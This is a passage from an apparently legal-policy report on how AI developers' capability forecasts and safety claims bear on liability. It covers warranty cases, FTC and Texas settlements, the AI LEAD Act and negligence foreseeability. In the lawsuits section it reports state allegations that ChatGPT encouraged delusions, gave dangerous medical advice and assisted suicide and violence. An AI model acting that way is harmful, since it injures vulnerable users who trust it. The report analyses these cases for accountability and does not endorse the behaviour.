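| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | none | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both sets of forecasts were too high for fixing bugs and far too low for hacking. The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated bug fixing. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

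The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Forecasters identified the right dangers but underestimated how much models would help people without expertise make weapons. In a negligence case against a developer, identifying the dangers may matter more than estimating their likelihood, since only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

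It is harder to predict when a model will reach a given capability. The time-horizon plot that METR replaced in November 2026 showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Going from a two-hour horizon to a 16-hour one takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the original seven-month pace and 12 at the newer one. The horizon from which a forecast starts is also uncertain. After METR (2026) revised its method in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate, and METR had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

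The pace of capability gains may be changing again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't easily use it to improve their own forecasts.

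AI models are not yet much help with forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well several models could predict changes in scores during a run. None did better overall than assuming the latest score would stay the same.

### Abilities that grow after release

Other people can improve the software around a model even if the developer leaves the model unchanged. This software, often called a scaffold, gives the model tools and organises its attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

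Newer models can also build scaffolds for older ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions about what other people believe. Scaffolds that the model built for itself raised its accuracy by up to 17 percentage points, and those built by stronger models raised it by up to 31. A model's capabilities a year after release therefore depend partly on models that didn't exist when its developer wrote the system card.

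Users can get better results from a model by running it several times or combining it with other models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covered 21 models and 16 tests, found that the usual single-run scores can significantly understate what models achieve when used in these ways.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed a measure called compute-equivalent gain for comparing different kinds of improvements. Researchers test a model with an improvement, then estimate how much training compute it would have needed to get the same score without it. If it would have needed five times as much, the gain is five. A developer could use this measure to allow for later improvements by estimating what its model could do if it had been trained with five times the compute.

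Further training can also make a model more capable. In 2023 OpenAI found that training GPT-4 on human feedback had barely changed its average exam results. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. A forecast that considers only the original training will miss these gains, and someone who can retrain a released model may improve it further.

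### Particular failures and rare behaviour

A customer can't predict from an accurate average which task will go wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks. A company relying on an agent may need a success rate far above 99%.

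Rare behaviour is difficult to predict for the simpler reason that a developer may test a model thousands of times, but users will send it billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial solution. They estimated the probability that the model would misbehave on each test query, rather than only recording whether it did. If the model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, for example, that probability is 0.1%. The highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it to much larger sets.

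One study used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 90,000. Its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Its forecasts of how often a model would receive a query that reliably produced bad behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven.

The researchers extended the method to at most a thousand times as many queries as the testers sent. It assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but criminals change their approach when one fails, so the method is better suited to predicting accidents than attacks.

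### What a careful developer could claim

The developer of the imaginary coding agent could make all three of its statements, but with very different margins of error.

Statement A, that the agent is for supervised maintenance of a customer's own software, needs little forecasting because the developer decides what to offer. If the statement also implies that the agent is good at maintenance, the developer can test this before release. An 80% success rate on 400 typical tasks has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the work on customers' software resembles the test tasks, since METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

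Statement B, that the agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, requires much more testing. To be 95% confident of it, the developer would need to run about 30,000 realistic tasks without a single loss (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). With fewer tests, it would have to extrapolate. If its estimate of 1 in 10,000 were too low by the factor of six or seven that Jones and colleagues found, the true rate would be about 1 in 1,500. The error may be even larger for agents, because Jones and colleagues tested answers to questions. A developer that extrapolates should therefore promise a rate several times higher than its best estimate.

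Statement C, that there is a 5% chance users will discover within a year that the agent can break into a well-defended network, is the least certain. The developer can foresee the kind of harm, but no study cited here shows that anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 10% one. If the developer based the 5% on past progress, and discoveries now come 1.3 to 3 times as fast, in line with METR's range for Anthropic, the chance would be between 6% and 14% (1 − 0.95^1.3 and 1 − 0.95^3). The Cybench forecasts also suggest that people tend to underestimate progress in hacking. A careful developer would give a range, such as 3% to 15%, and say what tools and further training it assumed users would have.

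## Liability when a claim proves false

When a product injures someone because it doesn't match what its maker said about it, the maker may have to pay even if it took every care and could not have foreseen the harm. This promise effect is the most direct answer to the defence that the harm was unforeseeable. It applies best to definite statements of fact, and usually protects only people who relied on them or dealt with someone who did.

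Statement B, that the hypothetical coding agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, is a good test of the law. We assume below that the true rate is 1 in 500 and that a customer can prove it, which requires statistical evidence.

### Three products that did not match their makers' claims

Sam Baxter bought a Ford sedan from a dealer in May 1930. Ford's catalogue described the windshield as "so made that it will not fly or shatter under the hardest impact". That October a pebble from a passing car hit the windshield, and Baxter lost his left eye to the flying glass.

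In *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932), reprinted in CALI's online law casebook chapter *Express Warranty*, Ford argued that it owed Baxter no warranty because it had no contract with him. The trial judge kept the catalogue out of evidence, but the Supreme Court of Washington ordered a new trial. The court thought it unjust to let manufacturers create demand by advertising, on radio, on billboards and in print, qualities their goods lack, and then escape liability because the buyer dealt with someone else. It stressed that an ordinary buyer could not easily tell that the claim about the glass was false.

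Baxter won the second trial. Ford appealed, complaining that the trial judge had excluded an expert who would have said that nobody made a better windshield. The Washington Supreme Court called that evidence immaterial in *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co* (1934). It said that Ford had a duty to know that its claims were true, and "[o]therwise, it should not have made them". An honest belief in the claims was no defence either.

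The Supreme Court of Texas dealt directly with foreseeability in *Crocker v. Winthrop Lab.* (1974). Glenn Crocker was a carpenter who needed pain relief after a hernia and frostbite. His surgeon let him use Talwin freely because a representative of its maker, Winthrop Laboratories, had insisted that it could not be addictive and was as harmless as aspirin. Crocker became addicted. He went into hospital to withdraw from the drug and left after six days with a very low tolerance. He died soon after another doctor gave him a narcotic injection.

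The jury found that Winthrop had told doctors Talwin would not cause dependence, that the surgeon relied on this, and that Crocker's dependence helped cause his death. But it also found that, given the medical knowledge of the time, Winthrop could not reasonably have foreseen that Talwin would addict an appreciable number of people. An appeals court treated this finding as a complete defence, but the Supreme Court of Texas disagreed. It held that if a drug company "positively and specifically" says that its product carries no danger of addiction, and the doctor relies on that, the company is liable when the statement proves false and harm results, "[w]hatever the danger and state of medical knowledge".

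The same court would not base the verdict on Winthrop's failure to warn of addiction, because that would have meant judging the warning by facts known only at the time of the trial. So Winthrop might well have escaped liability if it had said nothing about addiction. The jury accepted that the harm was unforeseeable, and the company still lost because of what it had said, which makes *Crocker* the best precedent for holding developers to their claims.

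The third case involved the Golfing Gizmo, a golf ball on a cord for practising at home. Its box said "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". Fred Hauter, aged 13, caught the cord with his club, and the ball swung round and hit his head, causing brain damage. The jury sided with the sellers, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the Supreme Court of California agreed with the judge in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975).

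The sellers said they meant the Gizmo was safe when the player hit the ball properly. The court replied that the sellers' own instructions showed they expected beginners to hit it badly, and that a consumer's reasonable belief mattered, not the seller's intent. A developer that called its agent safe, and later explained that it meant safe for expert users, could expect a similar reply.

These decisions are harsher than California's SB 53, which excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They are also narrower. Ford became liable only for injuries from flying glass, and the injured person still had to show that the false claim caused the harm.

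### The legal routes

A claimant today has several ways to make this argument. Two come from Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Reliance needed? | Carelessness needed? | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
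| Express warranty (Uniform Commercial Code, section 2-313) | The seller's statement of fact, promise, description or sample became part of the basis of the bargain, and the goods did not match it | Courts disagree | No | Financial loss, property damage and injury |
| Public misrepresentation (Restatement (Second) of Torts, section 402B) | A business that sells such products misstated to the public a material fact about the product's character or quality | Yes, and it must be justifiable | No | Physical harm to a consumer |
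| Product misrepresentation (Restatement (Third), Products Liability, section 9) | A business misrepresented a material fact about the product in connection with its sale | The misrepresentation must have caused the harm | No | Harm to people or property |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The developer gave false information without taking reasonable care to get it right | Yes | Yes | Mainly financial loss; a separate rule covers physical harm |
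| Consumer-protection law | A material claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, or the company lacked adequate evidence for it | Usually not, if a government sues | No | Government need not show an injury |

Every state has adopted at least part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for trade, according to Schweitzer's *Basis of the Bargain in E-Commerce* (2024). The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313* has the standard wording on how a warranty arises. A seller can create one without meaning to and without using words such as "guarantee" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*). Statement B could therefore be a warranty even if the developer thought of it as a research finding.

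This part of the Code governs sales of movable goods, and a customer who pays for online access to an agent may not be buying any. Judges have some latitude in such cases because the Code's official comments, reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, allow warranties to arise outside sales, for example when someone hires goods.

Section 402B has the same difficulty, because it covers "chattels", which also means movable goods. However, the claimant need not prove a defect, as the Colorado Supreme Court explained in *American Safety Equipment Corp. v. Winkler* (1982). This matters because an agent could be as reliable as anyone could make it and still fall short of its developer's claim. But 402B covers only physical harm, and a customer who loses only a database has probably not suffered any, so the section would mostly help people injured as a result of the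 loss.

Section 9 also covers property damage and drops the requirement that the claim be public, so it could apply to a figure given privately to one customer. But few courts have cited it and some have declined to adopt it, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Restatement (Third) of Torts § 9*.

Negligent misrepresentation brings back some of the argument about foresight. A developer that published "fewer than 1 in 10,000" after running 300 tests without a loss was careless, since 300 tests cannot support that figure. If it had run 30,000 realistic tests without a loss, it would probably not have been careless, even if the figure later proved wrong. The court examines how the developer arrived at its number, which is easier to judge than whether it should have imagined a particular accident.

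### Boasts and facts

Sellers are not liable for sales talk that lawyers call puffery. Tushnet (2019), in *On Puffery*, quotes a federal appeals court that defines it as either a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it or a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to opinion. She objects that courts assume, without evidence, that consumers ignore such talk.

The court regarded the Gizmo catalogue's promise that after a few hours' practice "you'll be challenging Jack Nicklaus" as puffery, but it treated "completely safe" as a description of an important characteristic of the product. It listed earlier decisions that had treated plain assurances of safety as factual, including one about a cosmetic called "safe" and another about a vaporiser called "practically foolproof". It also listed claims that had not been treated as factual, including that glassware was "as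 good [as] anyone else's" and that a jukebox "would probably not get out of order".

The jukebox claim was too soft to enforce partly because it included the word "probably". Many capability claims contain the same word, which should worry anyone who wants to enforce forecasts. Statement B is much firmer, because it names an event and gives a measurable rate. A figure in a system card also looks a lot like a technical specification. According to the Code's comments, such specifications can describe goods more exactly than ordinary language, and goods must conform to them if they become part of the bargain.

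The developer could still argue that it was reporting a test result, not promising how the agent would perform for customers. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on the wording. "In 30,000 internal tests we saw no data loss" is true if the tests happened as described. "The agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks" is not limited to the tests, and under *Hauter* a court would read it as a reasonable customer would. The imaginary chief executive's post that the agent is better than any human engineer would probably count as puffery. Lawyers have also disputed the line between puffery and factual claims in cases about Tesla's Autopilot.

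### Reliance

Before the Commercial Code, buyers generally had to prove that they relied on a seller's promise. Under the Code, the promise must instead have become "part of the basis of the bargain", and courts have disagreed ever since about what this means. *Hauter* describes two readings. On the first, courts presume that the buyer relied on the promise, and the seller may disprove it. On the second, reliance no longer matters, and the seller is bound by its statement unless the seller withdrew it before the sale or both sides understood that the goods would not match it. The court didn't have to choose between these readings because Fred Hauter had read the seller's statement on the box. Schweitzer argues for dropping the reliance requirement altogether, in part because of how people shop online.

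The comments favour buyers by requiring "no particular reliance". But a court that accepts this may still require some connection between the claim and the sale. A Hawaii appeals court held that reliance is not an essential element of a warranty claim, but it refused to enforce advertisements when there was no evidence that the buyer had known of them or received them during the bargaining.

Section 402B is stricter about reliance, and the claimant in *Winkler* failed on that point. Donald Winkler, a Denver police officer, wore an old riot helmet on his motorcycle, and it came off in a crash. He said he had relied on a picture of a motorcyclist on the box of a helmet the police had issued him four years earlier. The court held that any such reliance was unjustified, since he knew that motorcycle officers wore a different helmet. It also quoted the official commentary, under which the claim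 need not be the only reason for buying or using the product, as long as it was a substantial factor.

A company whose technical manager read statement B before buying the agent should be able to satisfy any of these tests. A company where nobody opened the system card would probably fail under 402B, and whether its warranty claim succeeded would depend on the state. Developers could make reliance easier to prove by showing customers their main claims at the time of sale, though they have little reason to do so voluntarily.

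Reliance also helps with a problem peculiar to claims about rates. Even if statement B had been true, the agent would have destroyed some data, so the developer can say that this customer's loss might have happened anyway. If the harm to be compensated is only the excess over the promised rate, the chance that a given loss belongs to the excess is:

1 − (claimed rate ÷ true rate)

If a developer claims that its system causes fewer than one loss in every 10,000 tasks, but the true rate is 1 in 500, there are 20 losses in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that a given loss would not have happened had the claim been true is then at least 95%. At a true rate of 1 in 6,000, that chance is only about 40%, if the claimed ceiling is taken as the baseline. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so a customer who argued this way would lose unless the true rate was more than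 double the claimed one.

A customer who relied on the claim does better to argue that it would have kept backups or bought a different agent had it known the true rate. That argument covers any loss the backups would have prevented, including one that would have occurred at the promised rate. The surgeon in *Crocker* gave similar evidence. He thought that without the assurance he could probably have kept his patient from becoming dependent on any drug.

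### Disclaimers

Developers' terms of use commonly disclaim all warranties. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* criticizes developers for attracting users with "grandiose claims" and then putting their real opinion of the product in the warranty terms. It argues that the law should require developers to write warranties that match principles such as accuracy and safety.

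The Code already does part of this for specific claims. Under its comments, a clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" cannot reduce a seller's obligation to supply what it described. If a warranty and a disclaimer cannot reasonably be read together, the warranty prevails. In *Hauter*, the sellers relied on a drawing of a golfer using the Gizmo correctly, and the court found this nowhere near clear enough to limit a promise of complete safety. So a developer that published statement B could not cancel it with a standard line providing the agent "as is".

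Two other clauses are more dangerous for customers:

- **Entire agreement.** A business contract may say that it contains everything the parties agreed. Under the parol evidence rule, which stops parties from using earlier statements to change a final written contract, the system card might then be inadmissible on the warranty claim. A careful customer would name the card in the contract.
- **Limited remedy.** The Code lets sellers restrict what they owe for a broken warranty, for instance to a refund. It presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. A company could prove that statement B was false and recover one month's subscription for a destroyed database.

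These contract terms do not bind the government when it enforces consumer-protection law, and a developer would have trouble applying them to an injured person who never agreed to them. In *Baxter*, the court rejected Ford's attempt to use its contract with the dealer, and the dealer's contract with Baxter, as a defence.

### People who never read the claim

Suppose a clinic reads statement B, decides it doesn't need daily backups, and has the agent maintain its records software. The agent deletes some patients' allergy records. A doctor then gives penicillin to one of those patients, who has never heard of the agent, and the patient is badly injured.

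The patient's best reply is that someone else relied on the claim for her. Crocker had not read Winthrop's materials either, and his surgeon's reliance was enough. But section 402B protects a "consumer", and Crocker took the drug himself, whereas the patient did not use the agent. The American Law Institute expressly left open whether the section covers anyone else.

Negligent misrepresentation may suit the patient better. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second), someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third parties whom they should expect the listener's actions to endanger. A developer that sells agents to clinics should expect patients to depend on the records. But the patient would have to prove that the developer was careless about its figure, so she would lose the main advantage of the promise effect.

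Her position under warranty law depends on where she lives. The Code offers states three versions of a rule on third parties. The narrowest protects only the buyer's family, household and guests, while the broadest protects anyone, including a company, whom the seller could reasonably expect to use the goods or be affected by them. California has not adopted any of the three, but *Hauter* held that people can sue there on an express warranty without a contract with the seller. In a footnote, the court added that a seller can no longer take comfort in the fact that an injured consumer never saw its warranty. That remark didn't decide the case, and the Hawaii decision on unseen advertisements supports the opposite view.

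None of this helps the hospital whose network a criminal attacked with the agent. Statement B is about accidental data loss, and the hospital's injury did not result from anyone's misplaced trust in that statement. The promise effect covers harms that a developer said would not happen or would be rare. A claimant must rely on other law for harms that the developer predicted or never mentioned.

### AI accuracy claims so far

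Regulators have acted against two small companies over figures much like the one in statement B, but no court ruled in either case on whether the figure was false.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, announced a complaint and proposed settlement. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), tests showed that the tool correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) puts the figure at 53.2% and gives a likely reason. Workado said the model was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but the FTC alleged that the training data consisted of abstracts of scholarly articles.

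According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned that model. This made it a deployer, as this report uses the term, but it was still responsible for what it told its customers.

The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it, so it did not have to show that the figure was false. This rule is useful for capability claims because it lets a regulator act when a test is missing, without waiting for an accident. A developer that published statement B after 300 tests would be open to action under it even if the true rate turned out to be 1 in 20,000.

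The settlement, which the FTC later made final, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence and notify its customers. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's announcement. The listed terms do not include refunds.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. The company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays, so about 54 of them could have contained a severe error even at the advertised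 limit.

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, saying that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Reports of the settlement include no measured rate to compare with the company's. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure, according to Healthcare Dive, and it paid no money. Under the settlement, it must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that Texas can end it sooner.

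Pieces is the real case closest to statement B, since both concern a rare error and depend heavily on what the company counts as an error. Texas also applied its consumer-protection law even though the customers were hospitals, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes. But there is no published measurement, so the case shows only that a state can make a company explain its number. Workado is stronger evidence that a claimed figure can be badly wrong.

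The states' cases against OpenAI are much larger and involve vaguer claims. Florida was the first state to sue the company, on 1 June 2026, with an 83-page complaint that also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the attorneys general allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

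Those allegations don't centre on an accuracy figure, so much may depend on what "safe" means for a chatbot. In the decisions listed in *Hauter*, courts treated even a simple assurance of safety as a statement of fact, which supports the states. OpenAI could respond that nobody expects a general-purpose chatbot to be risk-free, and that any assurance must be read with the limits the company disclosed. That response would be weaker for children, who are less likely to have read about those limits.

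### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, would put the promise effect into federal law and remove several of these obstacles. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It declares AI systems to be products and makes a developer liable on any of four grounds:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
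- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings. Here the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.
- It made an express warranty, the system did not conform to it, and that failure caused the harm.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The developer is then liable even if it took all possible care.

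Only the warranty ground requires neither a defect nor foresight. The bill defines an express warranty as "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" relating to the system. Unlike the Commercial Code, this definition doesn't require a seller to make the statement to a buyer or the statement to be part of a bargain, and it has no exception for opinions. System cards, advertisements and executives' posts could all qualify. "Positive" probably means definite, which would exclude a remark that the agent might be good at something. Statement B would almost certainly count as a warranty.

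The warranty ground also doesn't mention reliance. The harm must result from the system's failure to match the claim, not from anyone's belief in the claim. Since the bill lets individuals sue in federal court, the patient with the deleted allergy record could apparently do so without showing that she or the clinic had read the system card. Whether the clinic could sue is less clear, because the bill covers financial loss and refers to harm to businesses but lets only individuals, classes of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general sue.

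A developer would have two arguments against this reading. First, "express warranty" is an old legal term, and judges might assume that Congress meant to keep its traditional requirements. Second, the bill explicitly removes the need for a contract with the developer in claims over defective systems but not in warranty claims, which could suggest that a contract still matters for warranties. Adding one sentence to the bill could settle both points. Dropping reliance would also take away the customer's best answer to the problem of excess losses, so claims about rates would often depend on whether the true rate was more than double the promised one.

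The bill would make a contract term unenforceable if it waives a right or "unreasonably limits liability" for these harms. A clause that limits the customer to a refund would be an obvious target, though large companies that negotiated their contract could still dispute whether the limit is unreasonable. The bill would also let states keep stronger protections.

The bill has not become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the day Durbin retires from the Senate.

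## A developer's claims as evidence that a harm was foreseeable

A developer's warning can help an injured person who never read it. The promise effect mostly protects people who relied on a claim, so it doesn't cover the hospital whose network a criminal attacked with the imaginary coding agent. But the hospital can cite statement C, the developer's forecast of a 5% chance that users would find the agent able to break into well-defended networks, as proof that the developer knew of the danger. It can do this without showing a false statement, a contract or reliance, though it must also prove that the developer was careless, because knowing about a risk is not in itself wrongful.

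### From a published warning to proof of knowledge

The hospital first has to get the system card into evidence. Courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove their contents are true, but under the Federal Rules of Evidence a party may use its opponent's own statements against it. The developer can't rely on that rule when it quotes its own card in its defence, so it may have to call the people who ran the tests as witnesses.

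The date of the statement also matters. A card from March shows what the developer knew then, which bears on everything it did or failed to do afterwards. If the developer adds a warning in June, after the attack, the federal rules of evidence generally bar the hospital from using that warning to prove carelessness, because otherwise companies would hesitate to improve their warnings.

The card then does different work at each stage of a negligence claim.

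A judge decides whether the developer owed the hospital a duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) explains that states disagree about how foreseeability affects this decision. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it at this stage, so the card doesn't help establish a duty there. Most other states do consider it, and many of their courts look closely at the facts of the particular injury. In those states, statement C could keep a judge from dismissing the case before a jury hears it. The early warnings about LaMDA helped Megan Garcia avoid dismissal.

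**Breach.** The jury asks what a reasonable developer would have done, given how likely and how severe the harm was and what precautions were available. The hospital can use the card to show that this developer anticipated attacks on networks, so it doesn't need an expert to testify that a reasonable developer would have. It can then move on to the precautions, such as whether the developer checked who its customers were or watched for signs of an attack. Statement C doesn't show whether the developer took those precautions, and a developer that made the forecast and then spent heavily on safeguards has a good defence.

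To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was the general kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Because the developer forecast a break-in, its card largely settles this question. The criminal's choice to attack is less likely to excuse the developer if the developer predicted the ability that made the attack possible.

The card is no help with factual cause. The hospital still has to show that some reasonable safeguard would have stopped this criminal.

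Test results are usually better evidence of foreseeability than warnings. If the developer's records show that the agent broke into 3 of 20 test networks in February, its engineers knew by then that the agent could break into some networks. A warning that "AI systems may behave in unexpected and harmful ways" covers every possible injury, so it gives a jury almost no help in judging how likely this one was. Courts should give such boilerplate little weight, because otherwise every harm would count as foreseen even if no one had learned anything about the risk.

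### How generally to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how someone describes it. Here are four descriptions of the attack on the hospital:

| Description of the harm | Did statement C anticipate it? |
|---|---|
| AI software causes damage | Yes, but so would almost any warning |
| Someone uses the agent to break into a well-defended network | Yes, almost word for word |
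| A criminal uses the agent to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients wait longer for surgery | Not expressly, but hospitals have networks and delays are an obvious result |
| A criminal pairs the agent with a week-old tool, finds a flaw in the appointment software and delays one heart operation by nine hours | No, and no forecast could have |

If courts described harms as broadly as possible, every harm would be foreseeable, and if they described them as narrowly as possible, no developer would be liable.

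At the breach stage, most courts avoid the narrowest description of the harm. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they expose other people to the same range of dangers.

Proximate cause is less predictable. Courts require an injury of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk, but they also examine the specific injury and sometimes reject a claim because the chain of events was too strange. They can also accept an unusual chain of events. In one case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

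Some scholars think these rules will be hard to apply to AI. Yavar Bathaee, whose argument Abungu summarises, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. This is a fair question about the exact steps an agent will take, but a poor defence for a developer that has already published a forecast of the general result.

OpenAI has described the harm narrowly in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

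On that description, the harm is one person's secret plan. A broader description would be violence by a user whom the chatbot had helped or encouraged. OpenAI had described a similar risk two years earlier, in the system card attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The card listed "content useful for planning attacks or violence" among the things an early version of GPT-4 could produce. It also listed advice or encouragement for self-harm, which is relevant to *Raine*. OpenAI reported that it had trained the released version to refuse more of these requests, so the card is evidence of care as well as knowledge.

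The card would support a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly. It would be much weaker support for a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone, because OpenAI could know that some users will plan violence without knowing which ones. For the second claim, the plaintiff would need the shooter's conversations and proof of what OpenAI's staff or systems detected in them.

### Statement B and the Hand formula

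A published failure rate is especially useful at the breach stage, because a plaintiff can put it straight into Judge Hand's formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose customers give the coding agent 50 million tasks in a year, and each loss of data costs about $400 to repair. If we take the rate in statement B, 1 in 10,000, at face value:

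- Expected incidents: 50,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 5,000
- Expected harm: 5,000 × $400 = $2 million

The developer could have made the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything. This would have cost $500,000 a year and prevented $1 million of harm by halving the number of incidents, so leaving it out was careless.

The formula compares the safeguard's cost with the harm it would have prevented, rather than the whole $2 million. A $500,000 safeguard that stopped only a fifth of incidents would have saved $400,000, so the developer could reasonably have gone without it. The same reasoning limits how much a developer must do. If another $500,000 safeguard halved the 2,500 incidents that remain after the confirmation step is in place, it would save exactly $500,000, so the formula would not require it.

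The system card supplies only one of these numbers. The number of tasks comes from the developer's usage records, the cost of each loss from customers, and the effect of the safeguard from engineers, who may disagree. Statement B also gives a ceiling, "fewer than 1 in 10,000", and the developer may say its best estimate was 1 in 40,000. At that rate the safeguard would have saved only $250,000. The safeguard breaks even at a rate of 1 in 20,000, so the plaintiff's lawyers would want to see the tests behind the ceiling.

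A jury is supposed to judge the developer by what it knew or should have known at the time. Suppose the true rate turns out to be 1 in 500, as in the warranty example, so the agent destroys data 100,000 times and the safeguard would have saved $20 million. That rate would not make the developer careless if careful testing had supported a rate of 1 in 40,000. But a developer that had good reason to believe the rate was 1 in 10,000 would have been careless even by its own figure.

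The $400 average can also understate the harm. If one of the 5,000 incidents leads to a $5 million injury, like that of the patient whose allergy records the agent deleted, the expected harm rises from $2 million to $7 million. Such a patient would probably have the clearest negligence claim, because negligence law protects against physical injury more readily than financial loss, and a court may treat lost files as purely financial loss.

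### When the developer said it could not happen

Suppose the card had said instead that the agent "cannot break into a well-defended network", and the agent then broke into one. The denial may have been a broken promise, but it is mixed evidence of foresight. It shows that the developer had considered this danger, but also suggests that the developer thought the probability was close to zero. The important question is whether the developer had good grounds for thinking so.

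Suppose the developer had the agent attack a test network 20 times, and every attempt failed. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 20 attempts about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%). The developer would have needed 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. It could accurately report that the agent failed all 20 attempts, but it could not reasonably conclude from them that the agent was incapable of the attack.

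How the ability was discovered also helps to distinguish an honest surprise from poor testing. If users found it on the first afternoon with ordinary tools, a competent tester would probably have found it too. The developer has a much better excuse if the ability appeared ten months later, when someone combined the agent with software that a stronger model had written, because such gains are hard to forecast. An internal test that contradicted the denial would be far worse for the developer than either discovery, and could justify punitive damages.

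A developer that never tested its model was probably careless, but the injured person must still prove that a reasonable test would have revealed the ability. That is easier if the developer kept the model and an expert can run the missing test, giving the model only the tools available at release.

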